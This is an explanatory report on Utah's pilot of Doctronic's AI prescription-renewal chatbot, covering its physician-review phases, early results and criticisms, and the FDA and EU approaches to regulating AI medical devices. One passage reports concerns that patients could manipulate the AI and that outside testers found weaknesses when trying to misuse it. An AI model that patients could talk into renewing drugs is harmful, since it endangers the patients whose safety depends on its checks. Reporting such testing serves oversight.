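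Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes how AI prescribing works in Utah. Patients confirm that they are in Utah and send selfies and photo identification. A chatbot asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history. If the chatbot finds the prescription ineligible, the patient can get a free video consultation with a doctor. This happened to the Axios reporter, whose prescription would normally have been eligible.

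The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a new drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled or addictive substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot also excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables.

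Accounts differ on how much physicians review in the first phase. Axios (citing Politico) and Becker's report that they review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Healthesystems, in its summary of the terms, and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* give the figure as the first 250 patients in total. If the list covered 20 drug classes, the per-class requirement would mean 5,000 reviews.

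The pilot lasts 12 months and has three phases. In the second phase, according to Healthesystems, physicians review every AI renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only after it is issued. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and may refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

Under the version based on patients, the first phase is too small to rule out rare harm. If physicians found no serious error in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they found none in 1,250 patients, it could be as high as about 0.24%. Physicians reviewing a renewal also cannot see a side effect that appears weeks later, so the pilot needs to follow what happens to patients.

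### Results and criticism of the pilot

About three months after launch, every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic analysed cases where the AI and the physicians disagreed and rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at most. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

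Results from the first five months were published in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. Once review happens only afterwards, renewals like those 65 would reach the pharmacy before a physician checked them.

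Some of the 65 may be matters of opinion, in which case physicians would be overriding acceptable renewals. But the agreement rate could also make the AI look better than it is, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and people who see a recommendation first tend to stay close to it. The state has started an independent review. Having some physicians decide without seeing the AI's recommendation would show how much it influences those who do see it.

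The evidence from before the pilot was less relevant to renewing drugs. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company's 2025 study compared its AI with clinicians in urgent-care video consultations. The AI reached the same diagnosis as the clinicians in four out of five cases, and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99%. Renewing a drug involves other questions, such as whether a patient who feels well is overdue for a kidney test.

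Becker's describes concerns that patients with substance use disorders could manipulate the system and that the AI could miss subtle warning signs or drug interactions. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The state office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation. Doctronic also checks prescriptions against an interaction database.

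Some patients may also be unable to use the service because they lack internet access or technical skills (Drug Topics, 2026). Many patients learn that they have no refills left only when a pharmacy tells them. For those who can use the service, faster renewal could prevent missed doses, so unnecessary refusals could also harm patients. The pilot could measure this harm by recording how many days patients go without their drug.

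Utah can relax its own rules but not federal device law. The FDA's January guidance does not settle whether renewal software is a device. If it is, a successful state pilot would not replace federal authorisation.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy, according to its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

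*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes assessing risk on two scales. The first runs from output that does not direct the user, to output that directs an action, to action under professional supervision, to full autonomy. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Human supervision would then be one factor in the risk assessment instead of a dividing line.

The FDA also proposes to evaluate these products somewhat as the medical profession evaluates doctors, with tests of knowledge, supervised practice and periodic checks. Utah's phases follow a similar idea. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' review of a sample of outputs. Lenz says the FDA's benefit-risk guidance already allows this kind of trade-off, but that the agency has been reluctant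 to make it.

The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices or how much evidence each level of risk requires, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

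### How the American and European approaches compare

The FDA can fit oversight to the product. It can authorise a retinal screening device that works without a specialist's review, and recommend carefully designed fallback modes for closed-loop devices. This makes it easier to avoid safeguards that would do more harm than good. The weakness is that the FDA does not assess exempt software, on the assumption that clinicians will catch its errors.

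The EU's AI Act will instead require all high-risk systems, whether they advise or act, to be designed for human oversight. Hospitals will also have to assign competent people to oversee them, whereas the FDA's decision-support guidance sets no duties for hospitals. The general design requirement leaves it unclear what "appropriate and proportionate" oversight means for a particular device, and may lead manufacturers to add controls that do not help patients.

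United States and European rules are similar in some respects. Notified bodies also assess European devices product by product, and the skin-cancer software DERM has European certification for autonomous use. The AI Act does not require a clinician to check every case either.

US and EU rules differ most for advisory software. A program that ranks cancer drugs and shows a doctor the underlying studies can avoid US device regulation altogether. In the EU, the same program would probably need a notified body's assessment and, from August 2028, a way for people to override and stop it. That gives European patients more protection if the doctor misses an error, but they may wait longer for a useful program, or never get it if the developer decides the assessment costs too much.
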